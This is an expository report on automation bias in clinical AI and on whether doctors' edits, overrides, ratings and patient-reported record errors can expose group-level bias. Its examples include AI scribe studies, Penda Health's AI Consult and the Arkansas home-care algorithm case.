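Seeing patients' outcomes may not be enough to stop doctors from accepting wrong AI outputs. In two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 223 doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI sorted each fictional patient into a group supposedly more or less responsive to the drug. The doctors decided whether to prescribe it and then learned whether the patient had recovered. Khusainov (2026), in a Russian news report on the experiments, writes that doctors often followed the AI's sorting even when the outcomes contradicted it, and that in one experiment they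 failed to recognise that the drug did not work at all. This is discouraging for doctors' ability to notice group-level disparities, because they saw the outcomes and had only two groups to compare.

Training could do more about a disparity that has already been measured. For example, a hospital could tell its doctors that a score underestimates illness in patients who need an interpreter, and ask them to examine those patients before relying on the score. General advice to be critical gives doctors no reason to doubt a recommendation that looks sensible.

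### Accuracy cues and a traffic light

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that changed what doctors see on the screen. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a confidence rating with a coloured light.

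Three LLMs from different developers each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the color of the light. According to the trial registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was in between.

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The evidence is better than for most remedies because the researchers randomised the physicians and the graders did not know who had seen the cues. But the physicians saw both cues together, so either could have produced the benefit. The planted errors were also serious, and other LLMs may detect such errors more easily than the subtler mistakes an LLM makes unprompted.

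The light would probably do little about a group-level disparity. If all three LLMs shared a bias like the one Omar and colleagues found in mental health referrals, their confidence in the recommendation would be high and the light would not turn red. Even an unbiased panel might approve each recommendation, because each could be defensible on its own.

The accuracy figure is an average, so it would be too high for any group the model is less accurate for. A hospital that measured accuracy for each group could show doctors the relevant figure for each patient, which would help them decide when to check the model's output more carefully.

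### Judging the case before seeing the output

Clinicians can also commit to their own answer before they see the system's. This should weaken anchoring and give them something to compare the output with. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other answered first and could then revise.

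Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 75%, and 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. So answering first had no clear advantage, and it may have led some physicians to keep a worse answer.

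But Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored higher than the physicians alone. An independent first judgement is most valuable when the AI is wrong, which this trial was not designed to test. There were some signs that the AI did harm. In 8% of cases, physicians who had answered first scored lower on diagnosis and next steps after consulting it.

The LLM also anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answer. A doctor who underestimates pain in some group could therefore get the same underestimate back as a second opinion. To prevent this, the software would have to finish its analysis without access to the doctor's view, then wait to show the results.

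Clinicians may also become worse at making judgements without AI. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that had begun to use AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. A change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall, but if doctors do lose the skill, their first judgements will be a weaker check on the AI.

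A single clinician who decides before seeing the software's suggestion does little to correct a disparity between groups. A doctor who would have offered Ana a home visit may still accept the software's suggestion of a leaflet, because the guidelines allow both. The doctor's own judgement may also be biased, as doctors' judgement may have been in the veterans' emergency departments.

If a hospital stored the clinician's first judgement, the software's output and the final decision for every patient, its data team could calculate how much the software had changed decisions for each patient group. Suppose doctors initially chose a home visit equally often for patients with and without interpreters, but after seeing the recommendation switched to a leaflet twice as often for those with interpreters. The data team could detect this difference even if no doctor had suspected it, provided the hospital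 had enough patients in each group.

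## Edits, overrides and feedback buttons in daily practice

A hospital that does not record clinicians' first judgements can still record how they respond to the software's output. Clinicians edit its drafts and override (reject or change) its recommendations, and some systems also let them rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These records come from the care of real patients and can build up over months. But unlike in experiments, where researchers plant the errors, nobody knows which outputs are wrong until someone checks them.

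| Trace | What it can reveal about bias | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to drafts | Which facts the software gets wrong, and for which patients | Errors the clinician overlooked; edits for billing or style can look like corrections |
| Overrides | Recommendations that clinicians reject more often for one group | The reason for the override; wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted |
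| Ratings | What a user liked or disliked, sometimes with a comment | The opinions of everyone who did not rate |

### Scribe notes at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try an ambient scribe, which drafted 7,545 notes. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked each physician to rate 20 drafts from their own clinics. Despite repeated reminders, the physicians rated only 356 drafts, or 4.7% of the notes. They looked for four kinds of problem and scored the risk to the patient from 0 to 5.

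| Problem | Notes with the problem | Notes where the risk was 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The draft left out something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| It contained something nobody had said | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| It misattributed or wrongly included something said in the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| It showed bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The bias question was whether the note seemed to include or omit information in a way that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable or legally protected groups. A physician can answer this when, for example, a note mentions a patient's immigration status for no medical reason. But the answers cannot show whether the scribe works equally well for different groups.

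Suppose that 20 of the 356 notes came from visits with an interpreter, and that the scribe left something important out of six of them and 58 of the other 336. The total would still be 64, but the omission rates would be 30% and 17%. Each physician would correctly report an omission, and none would have a reason to report bias, because the disparity appears only when the two groups are compared. Even someone who compared the rates could not conclude much, since a gap this size could easily arise by chance with only 20 interpreter visits.

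Another weakness of the omission question is that it compared the scribe's draft with what the physician would have written. A doctor who tends to record less about some patients' pain would find nothing missing from a draft with the same gap.

Taylor and colleagues linked each rating to the patient's characteristics, so a hospital that used their method on many more notes could compare error rates between groups. That comparison would probably reveal more about bias than the bias question does.

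### What edits can show

The scribe's supplier measured how much the UC Davis physicians changed in 960 of the notes. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) as drafted. A note may go unedited because nobody read it or because it needed no changes. Many probably needed none, since the physicians found no problem in 68% of the notes they rated.

A clinician can also edit a note and still overlook its errors. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a children's emergency department that analysed 117 sets of discharge documents, 58 of them drafted by an LLM. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that counted edits would have concluded that they were checking the drafts well. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the LLM had added, but corrected only six of the 22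 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. A wrong expansion still reads normally, for example when a draft says "multiple sclerosis" but "MS" stood for mitral stenosis, a heart condition. None of the errors left in the final medical records was rated seriously consequential.

Edits can also make a draft worse. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 cases. The LLM drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before the physicians edited them and 4.23 afterwards. Software trained to imitate the edited versions may learn to leave out useful details.

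Two studies at the University of California, Irvine show that clinicians edit AI-drafted notes for varied reasons. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edits by 73 clinicians. About 40% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications, 18% the patient's social circumstances, and 9% details such as name, age or pronouns. Some edits were counted in more than one category. The researchers developed their 11 categories from the edits, and none is for bias.

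In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same team asked 30 clinicians why they edit. Several blamed transcription errors on accents or unclear audio. Clinicians also said that when relatives or interpreters were in the room, the software could attribute one person's words to another. In one case it recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. These errors probably affect patients who have strong accents or use interpreters more than others, and comparing edits across patient groups might show this.

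But the clinicians also edited to satisfy insurers, shorten the text or protect themselves legally. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus". A hospital would need to separate these changes from factual corrections before comparing groups.

A comparison of edits between patient groups would also have to allow for differences between clinicians. At UC Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. If two groups of patients tend to see different doctors, their notes may contain different numbers of edits even when the drafts are equally good. Comparing each doctor's edits across their own patients would avoid this problem. But if doctors who are rushed by an interpreted consultation skim the draft, those patients' notes will still contain fewer edits, and the software will seem to work better for them.

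### Why clinicians override

Few studies of predictive systems report how often clinicians override them. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review of 50 studies, found that only four reported override rates, which ranged from 12% to 38%. For older drug-prescription alerts, a review cited in *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found rates from 46% to 96%.

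A hospital can learn little about bias from an override rate unless it knows why clinicians disagreed. Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude distinguish five reasons. The table applies them to a recommendation to start a heart failure drug.

| Reason for the override | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient has told the doctor about not taking their medicines, but the record doesn't mention it | Add the information to the input |
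| Medical disagreement | The doctor thinks the patient's potassium level makes the drug unsafe | Reconsider the recommendation |
| Practical obstacle | The doctor agrees but has no time to explain the drug today | Exclude the override from training |
| Local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the rule to the software |
| Lack of skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient instead | Support the clinician |

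Overrides made because information is missing are especially useful for finding biased inputs. If doctors often override a score because they know of symptoms that the record lacks, and most of those patients use interpreters, the records for that group are probably incomplete. But clinicians do not normally label overrides as due to missing information, so developers have to infer the reason or ask.

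A system that learns from overrides but not the reasons for them can stop giving good advice. In an example from *Learning from Disagreement*, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject a heart failure drug because they are unsure how to start it. The software treats the rejections as evidence of a poor recommendation and stops making it. This could also create a disparity. If clinics in poorer areas have fewer staff who know how to start the drug, software that adapts to each clinic could stop recommending it for their patients, who would benefit as much as anyone else.

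The proposed remedy gives more weight to skilled clinicians. Suppose a clinician's preferred treatment is better than the software's recommendation by an amount d. The model assumes that the clinician will prefer it with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d)),

where β increases with the clinician's skill in that area of medicine. If d is 1, a skilled clinician with a β of 3 prefers the better treatment 95% of the time, and a novice with a β of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. If the software's recommendation is instead the better one by the same amount, the skilled clinician still overrides it 5% of the time and the novice 38%. An override by the skilled clinician is therefore about 20 times as likely when the recommendation is worse as when it is better. For the novice, it is only about 1.6 times as likely, so the software should learn much less from it.

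The method depends on estimating each doctor's skill correctly. A doctor whose patients mostly belong to a group for whom the software works badly will have good reason to override it often. If the software rates that doctor as less skilled as a result, it will discount the overrides that could have exposed the bias. The company is still testing the framework.

Acceptance can be even less informative than an override. One of the imagined clinicians in the same paper accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Her acceptances would look like agreement, but they are almost no evidence of whether the software is right.

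Managers can also change how often clinicians override. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, an LLM tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool reviews the record while the clinician fills it in, and shows green if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a safety-critical one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert, but they don't have to change their decision.

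At first, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, judged them generally sound, and began to coach the staff and tell them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share then fell to about 20%. The change probably helped patients on average, since independent physicians found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying LLM, funded the study and helped write it.

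But clinicians who know that managers count unresolved alerts may give in when they only mildly doubt an alert. One clinician at Penda complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. That clinician may well have been right, but persisting would have worsened their ranking. Overrides at Penda therefore became weaker evidence of the tool's errors as managers pressed staff to follow it.

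Penda also ran AI Consult in the background for clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen. A hospital could use the same design to look for bias. If treatment differed between two groups of patients only when clinicians could see the alerts, the tool would be the likely cause.

### How few answers get a rating

Penda's clinicians could rate each AI Consult response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They rated 19,493 of 155,450 responses (12.5%), and 1,069 of those ratings were negative, which is 5.5% of the ratings and about 0.7% of all responses.

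The other 99.3% were not necessarily sound. The independent physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where AI Consult's final verdict on treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where its final verdict on diagnosis was green. These physicians often disagreed with one another about what counted as an error, and a safety tool cannot be expected to catch everything. Even so, the gap between these error rates and the small share of negative ratings suggests that most of the tool's failures to warn drew no negative rating. Clinicians who saw a green tick had no warning to disagree with, just as they have none when a sepsis alert fails to appear.

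Ratings were rarer still at a Stanford medical centre where staff can ask an LLM about a patient's record. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) reports 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, of which 1,196 (1.6%) were rated. The paper once describes this as 1.6% of users, but the counts are of interactions. About a third of the 878 ratings analysed were negative.

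At a rating rate of 1.6%, 10,000 answers produce 160 ratings. If a group makes up 5% of patients, about eight of those ratings will concern that group. The table compares this rate with those at Penda and UC Davis.

| Source of the rates | Ratings per 10,000 outputs | Ratings for a group making up 5% of patients | Complaints among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: 1.6% rated, 33% negative | 160 | 8 | 2.7 |
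| Penda: 12.5% rated, 5.5% negative | 1,250 | 63 | 3.4 |
| UC Davis: 4.7% rated, 1.1% marked for bias | 470 | 24 | 0.3 |

Penda collected ratings at about eight times Stanford's rate, but so few of them were negative that it would have little more evidence about this group than Stanford would.

Suppose that users would reject 20% of the answers about the smaller group and 10% of the answers about everyone else. By the formula for fairness audits, reliably detecting this difference would take about 2,600 ratings, including about 130 for the smaller group. If users rate 1.6% of answers, collecting that many ratings would take about 160,000 answers, or nearly 16 months of use at Stanford. The software would probably have changed by then. Stanford's system already used two LLMs during the study, and users rejected 47% of rated answers from one and 26% from the other.

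This calculation assumes that people rate answers at random, which they don't. Residents (doctors in specialist training) used the Stanford system often but rarely rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often. Unell and colleagues also suspect that users are more likely to rate an answer when they feel strongly about it. If the staff who treat the smaller group are less inclined to rate answers, they may not submit even those eight ratings.

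Different kinds of staff also have different standards. In Stanford's cardiology department, physicians rejected nine of ten rated answers and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. Physicians who gave reasons complained of false information or missing clinical details, while nurse practitioners may have been satisfied with a general summary. Across the hospital, the user's department alone predicted rejection slightly better than the content of the question alone.

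These differences can create a false disparity between groups of patients. Physicians across the hospital rejected 33% of the answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected 17%. Suppose nurse practitioners give 80% of the ratings for one group of patients and physicians give the rest, while the shares are reversed for another group. Even if the answers are equally good for both groups, users will reject about 20% of the rated answers in the first and 30% in the second. The same effect could also hide a real disparity. To avoid both errors, the data team would have to compare ratings from the same kind of staff, which leaves even fewer ratings for each comparison.

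### Comments that led to a repair

Written comments can be more useful than ratings because they can identify a specific fault. Canvas Medical, a US supplier of electronic health records, collected 107 pieces of feedback over three months from clinicians using its ambient scribe. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used this feedback.

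Users reported in eight comments that the scribe had attributed words to the wrong person. In one case, it recorded a father's psychiatric problems as his daughter's. The engineers traced the fault to vague instructions for telling speakers apart. They rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to speech recognition software that identified speakers better. These complaints then fell sharply. Over the three months, error reports fell from 79% to 30% of all feedback, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%.

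This is good evidence that user feedback can prompt a repair, and the repair may have reduced a disparity that nobody had measured. The clinicians at UC Irvine found that scribes confused speakers when relatives or interpreters were present, so better speaker recognition should help patients who come with either. Clinicians only had to report errors in individual notes, without recognising a pattern across groups.

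The percentages are weaker evidence that the scribe improved overall, because they describe the mix of comments, not the number of errors per note. They could fall in a similar way if users grew tired of reporting faults. Canvas Medical also tested seven versions of the scribe on 823 cases. The median score stayed at about 84% through the first four versions, which included changes to the instructions, and rose to about 95% when the company moved to newer LLMs. Clinicians' comments helped fix particular faults, but most of the gain in test scores seems to have come from better models.

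A comment can also point directly to a group of patients. In Penda's staff survey, one clinician asked for AI Consult to include current guidelines for groups such as pregnant women. One of Penda's patient safety reports concerned a drug that a patient should not have received in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult had not suggested a safer alternative. Together, the two items would justify an audit of the tool's advice for pregnant women, a group that thumbs-down clicks alone would not have pointed to. Neither item proves that the tool served pregnant women worse than other patients.

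### Retraining on labels the AI has influenced

Developers can use clinicians' decisions to retrain a model or check its accuracy, treating the final decision as the correct answer, or label. But a clinician who saw the AI's output before deciding may have copied a mistake from it. The label then contains the same mistake, and the AI appears to have been right.

Suppose an AI image reader misses 20 of 100 pneumonias in women and 10 of 100 in men. Radiologists review every image and catch half of the misses in men but only a quarter of those in women, perhaps because the signs are fainter.

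| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the AI misses | 20 | 10 |
| Missed cases that radiologists catch | 5 | 5 |
| Cases in the hospital's records | 85 | 95 |
| AI's miss rate according to the records | 5 of 85 (5.9%) | 5 of 95 (5.3%) |

The true miss rates differ by ten percentage points, but in the hospital's records they differ by less than one. An audit using these records would find the AI almost equally accurate for both sexes. The records also label 15 women with pneumonia as healthy, compared with five men, so retraining the model on them could make the bias worse.

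An experiment with knee X-rays shows how much the choice of labels can matter. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 images, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI trained on the labels of a public image collection. Measured against that collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then labelled the images independently and considered 23 of them too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

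If the collection's labels and the AI both miss the same case of arthritis, a student who agrees with the AI is marked right, and one who correctly disagrees is marked wrong. Scoring students this way would reward automation bias and penalise the vigilance that the check depends on. However, the panel's members often disagreed with each other, so their labels are also uncertain. The students also had no medical training. Because the study did not retrain a model, it supports the concern about how developers score human decisions more directly than the concern about retraining.

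A hospital can avoid the problem by basing some labels on evidence the AI did not influence, such as a later laboratory result, or on the judgment of experts who have not seen the AI's output. These labels take longer to collect and cost more than a record of what clinicians accepted.

### Who examines the traces

Edits, overrides and ratings can lead to a repair only if someone examines them. A review of 12 studies of clinical AI found that nearly all projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises the review and concludes that oversight vanishes when the software goes live. That conclusion goes further than the finding, because a hospital may monitor its software without describing the process in a study. Penda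 and Canvas Medical did continue to collect and use feedback.

Two AI deployments in the NHS also had gaps. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* found that staff lacked a clear route for reporting disagreements between clinicians and the AI, so a clinician might have overridden an output without knowing whom to tell. It also found that plans for monitoring the systems and deciding when to stop them were limited. The deployments were better prepared on procurement and data protection.

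By contrast, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia told the digital health news site Pulse+IT that a feedback loop based on clinicians' overrides was among the most valuable safeguards for the AI triage system at the national virtual care service. This is one manager's account of her own service, and it includes no figures for the repairs that followed.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) suggests that developers with a working feedback loop should be able to show outsiders that reviewers' findings changed the system's thresholds or responses, and that automated checks agree more closely with human reviewers over time. The changes are more convincing evidence, because agreement may also rise when reviewers get used to the automated checks and accept their results too readily.

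The same paper warns that occasional review by clinicians will miss important failures and that reviewing every message would exhaust them. A hospital could instead ask clinicians to review a random sample of outputs from each group of patients. Distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 20% error rate takes 196 outputs per group by the earlier formula, or 392 for two groups. The UC Davis form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, so 392 forms would take a little over four hours of staff time, plus the time to read the notes.

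This would be quicker than waiting 16 months for volunteers to press a button, but it would still take work. The UC Davis physicians completed fewer than 60% of the ratings they had agreed to do, and many hospitals would struggle to find 196 recent notes for their smallest groups. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, still lists auditing subgroups with few labels as a question for future research. The reviewers would also need a better standard than their own habits for judging the notes. Taylor and colleagues suggest having several people compare each draft with a transcript of the recorded visit, which would reveal omissions the treating doctor had not noticed.

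## What patients can notice and what they cannot

Patients hear the same consultation as the doctor, so they can check the note against their memory. They know their medical history, including parts no hospital recorded. After the visit, they learn whether they could follow the advice and whether it worked. Suppose an asthma clinic sends Ana a leaflet in English, which she can't read. The clinic's records show that she received advice, but only Ana knows that she couldn't use it.

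In *Patients as diagnostic collaborators*, Blease and Bell (2019) argued that research on wrong and missed diagnoses had focused on how doctors think and work, with much less attention to what patients could contribute. They wanted doctors to share their visit notes with patients, partly so that patients could correct errors in the notes.

### Mistakes that patients find in their records

*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three US health systems that had put visit notes online. The survey invited 136,815 patients in 2017, and 29,656 responded. The analysis covers 22,889 respondents who had read at least one note in the past year. Of these readers, 4,830 (21.1%) had at some point found what they thought was a mistake, not counting spelling. Of those who found one, 2,043 (42.3%) called it serious, which is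 about one in 11 of all the readers.

The researchers also sorted 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. About 28% concerned a diagnosis, 24% the patient's medical history and 14% medications or allergies. A pianist who had seen a doctor about hand pain read that there was no pain in the hand. Another patient, who had spent five days emptying a drain after a hip operation, read that the operation had needed no drain.

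Nobody checked the notes independently, so some of these reported mistakes may have been misunderstandings or disagreements. But at least one clinician agreed at once that a note was wrong. The patient carried a BRCA1 gene variant, which raises the risk of breast cancer, but found the opposite recorded in the note, and the surprised clinician corrected it.

*Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* found that 590 of the 1,655 comments patients wrote on their records (35.7%) concerned errors, missing information or disagreement with the record. Patients commonly explained what the record should have said, for example that the injury was to the left foot, not the right. Almost a quarter of the comments contained complaints, some about misgendering or doctors not taking the patient seriously. Comments like these could point to bias in the record, which software later uses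 as input.

Patients are a useful check on errors in the information a model receives about their own case. If Ana could read her notes, she could point out the two missing symptoms.

### Notes and summaries written by AI

No one seems to have published a count of the errors that patients find in AI-drafted notes yet. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, one of the largest patient surveys on the subject, found that most respondents thought the scribe was helpful and wanted their clinician to use it again. The survey included no question about whether they thought the notes were accurate.

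Patients could probably catch some of a scribe's errors easily. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock visit, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. A scribe's note recorded that the clinician had applied the splint. A real patient would have gone home wearing the brace and wouldn't need medical knowledge to see that the note was wrong.

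Omissions are probably harder to spot than invented statements, because the reader has to remember what should be there. They may also be more common. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from experiments with LLM-written notes. The rate was 1.47% for invented statements and 3.45% for omissions.

Patients have much less information to judge the AI by when it summarises a scan report. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* reports that 31 of 118 patients felt confident that they understood the original radiology report, while 116 felt confident that they understood ChatGPT's summary. Radiologists judged that 100 of 120 summaries represented the findings "extremely" or "very" well. The other 20 were not necessarily wrong, but a patient who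 had struggled with the original report could hardly have spotted an error in them.

In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, radiologists and general practitioners reviewed the simplified reports before any patient read them and considered 10.5% potentially misleading.

### The Arkansas home-care cuts

Patients can also notice a change in the care they receive. Hundreds of patients in Arkansas noticed one after the state changed how it allocated home care under Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously decided how many hours of help each disabled or elderly person needed. In January 2016 the state began to calculate the hours with an algorithm, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. The algorithm was a fixed set of rules, not a model trained on data. An assessor filled in a long questionnaire,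 and the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort people into categories, each with its own number of hours.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week. After her 2016 assessment she was due to receive 32, though her condition had not improved. She protested, but neither she nor the assessor seemed to understand what had happened. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who led the challenge. The plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* alleged that they had lost an average of 43% of their hours, according to Justia's summary of the case.

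De Liban's team found out about the algorithm only after suing. During the case, they asked one of its designers, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, to work through the assessment of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs. The state's lawyer then told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation for her. The supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems, and had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The Markup (2020) reports that the mistakes lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

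| What came to light | Who found it | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours fell although the person was no better | The people receiving care | Their own earlier hours |
| Many others had lost hours too | People in the programme and Legal Aid | Hundreds of complaints |
| An algorithm had set the hours | Lawyers | A lawsuit |
| The software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy | Lawyers and the algorithm's designer | A full assessment, the correct rules and answers from the supplier |

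The errors were a form of bias, since they fell on people with particular conditions. But the people affected could not have identified the errors from the cuts alone, because many cuts had other causes and hours lost to a coding mistake looked the same as hours the state had meant to cut. Fries estimated that leaving out diabetes had disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries, though he did not consider the omission an error, and New York used the same version. In a programme of 8,000, 19% is about 1,500 people, so most of the 4,000 who faced cuts must have faced them for some other reason. The state said the new assessments were more objective and that many people had gained hours.

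In May 2018 the court barred the state from using the algorithm because the public notice of the new rule had not properly described the change. It did not rule on the algorithm's accuracy. The ruling came 28 months after the algorithm came into use. Individual appeals had achieved little by then, with nine successes among 196 people at one count. According to De Liban's account, the legislature later told the state to drop the system. De Liban told Axios that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). Disputes continued after the state replaced the algorithm, and it paid $460,000 to settle a later suit over cuts in the same programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

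A similar dispute is under way in Nebraska over an assessment tool from interRAI, the research group whose algorithm Arkansas used. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a man whose funding the state cut by 35% although his condition had not improved. His lawyers object that the state won't explain the criteria. *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives* (Reyes, 2026) reports the same complaint from other families about their relatives' results. The state has hired consultants to review the tool, according to *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool* (Dunker, 2026). As in Arkansas, the families' evidence is a good reason for a review, but it can't show whether the software contains an error.

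### Outputs with nothing to compare

The people in Arkansas noticed the change because their hours were cut. Someone who joined the programme in 2017 and was allotted too few hours would have had no earlier figure to compare them with. The Black patients whom the US care-management score ranked too low also had no basis for comparison. The care-management programme never offered them a dedicated nurse, and patients are unlikely to complain about not being offered something they did not know was possible.

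Patients also see only their own result, so Ana would not know that Ben received a visit. People in the Arkansas programme partly overcame this limit by talking to one another, and a patient helped to expose the flaw in the UK's liver transplant score. The limit is harder to overcome for people who don't know anyone else the same software has assessed.

Many patients do not know that software assessed them. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) notes that doctors don't usually discuss decision-support tools with patients, even though the tools affect treatment. In a survey it cites, 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. A patient who doesn't know about the software may blame the doctor for a strange decision, and any complaint will then go to people who are not looking for a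 fault in a model.

### Trust in fluent answers

When patients see an AI's answer, they may find it convincing whether or not it is right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had an LLM answer 150 questions that patients had asked on a health website. Four physicians rated 56% of the LLM's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Across three experiments, the researchers then showed 300 lay people a mixture of accurate AI answers, inaccurate AI answers and answers by doctors.

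In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, about the rate expected by chance. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 on a five-point scale whether they were right or wrong.

On average, participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow them, including advice that could have harmed them or sent them to seek unnecessary care. This is more worrying than confusing an AI with a doctor, which does no harm if the advice is good.

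The LLM in this study is now several generations old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But a later dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that lay people have not become better at judging when to trust AI.

A better objection to applying these results to patients is that Shekar and colleagues' participants judged answers to strangers' questions, so they could not use what they knew about their own bodies. A patient with a penicillin allergy has a good chance of rejecting advice to take penicillin, however well the LLM words it. The experiments show that lay people struggle to judge general medical claims, but provide little evidence about whether patients notice errors that contradict their own history. Biased advice often does not contradict that history, as when an LLM recommends a mental health assessment to a homeless patient who is indeed under stress.

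Some researchers doubt that users can be expected to verify an LLM's answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes that people may lack the medical knowledge to do so, and that deciding whether to ask an LLM about a given problem at all may be more useful. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians rated LLM answers for accuracy and potential harm, while lay people rated only how trustworthy, clear and usable the answers were.

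People are more suspicious of AI in general than of a particular answer it gives them. Colliver, Parisini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology*, surveyed 475 people in the UK, 85% of them current or former cancer patients. Only 3% completely trusted AI to make accurate and unbiased healthcare decisions, and 16% did not trust it at all. Of those who described a concern, about a third mentioned errors or unfairness. A patient who distrusts AI may well welcome an investigation into bias, but general distrust does not help anyone identify which outputs are biased.

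### Who finds mistakes and who complains

Bell and colleagues' survey suggests that the patients most exposed to some biases report fewer mistakes. The researchers compared how likely different patients were to report a serious mistake, after adjusting for factors such as age, health and the number of notes read.

| Patients | Compared with | Relative likelihood of reporting a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
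| High school education or less | Four-year college degree | 0.57 |
| Main home language other than English or Spanish | English | 0.60 |
| Asian | White | 0.63 |
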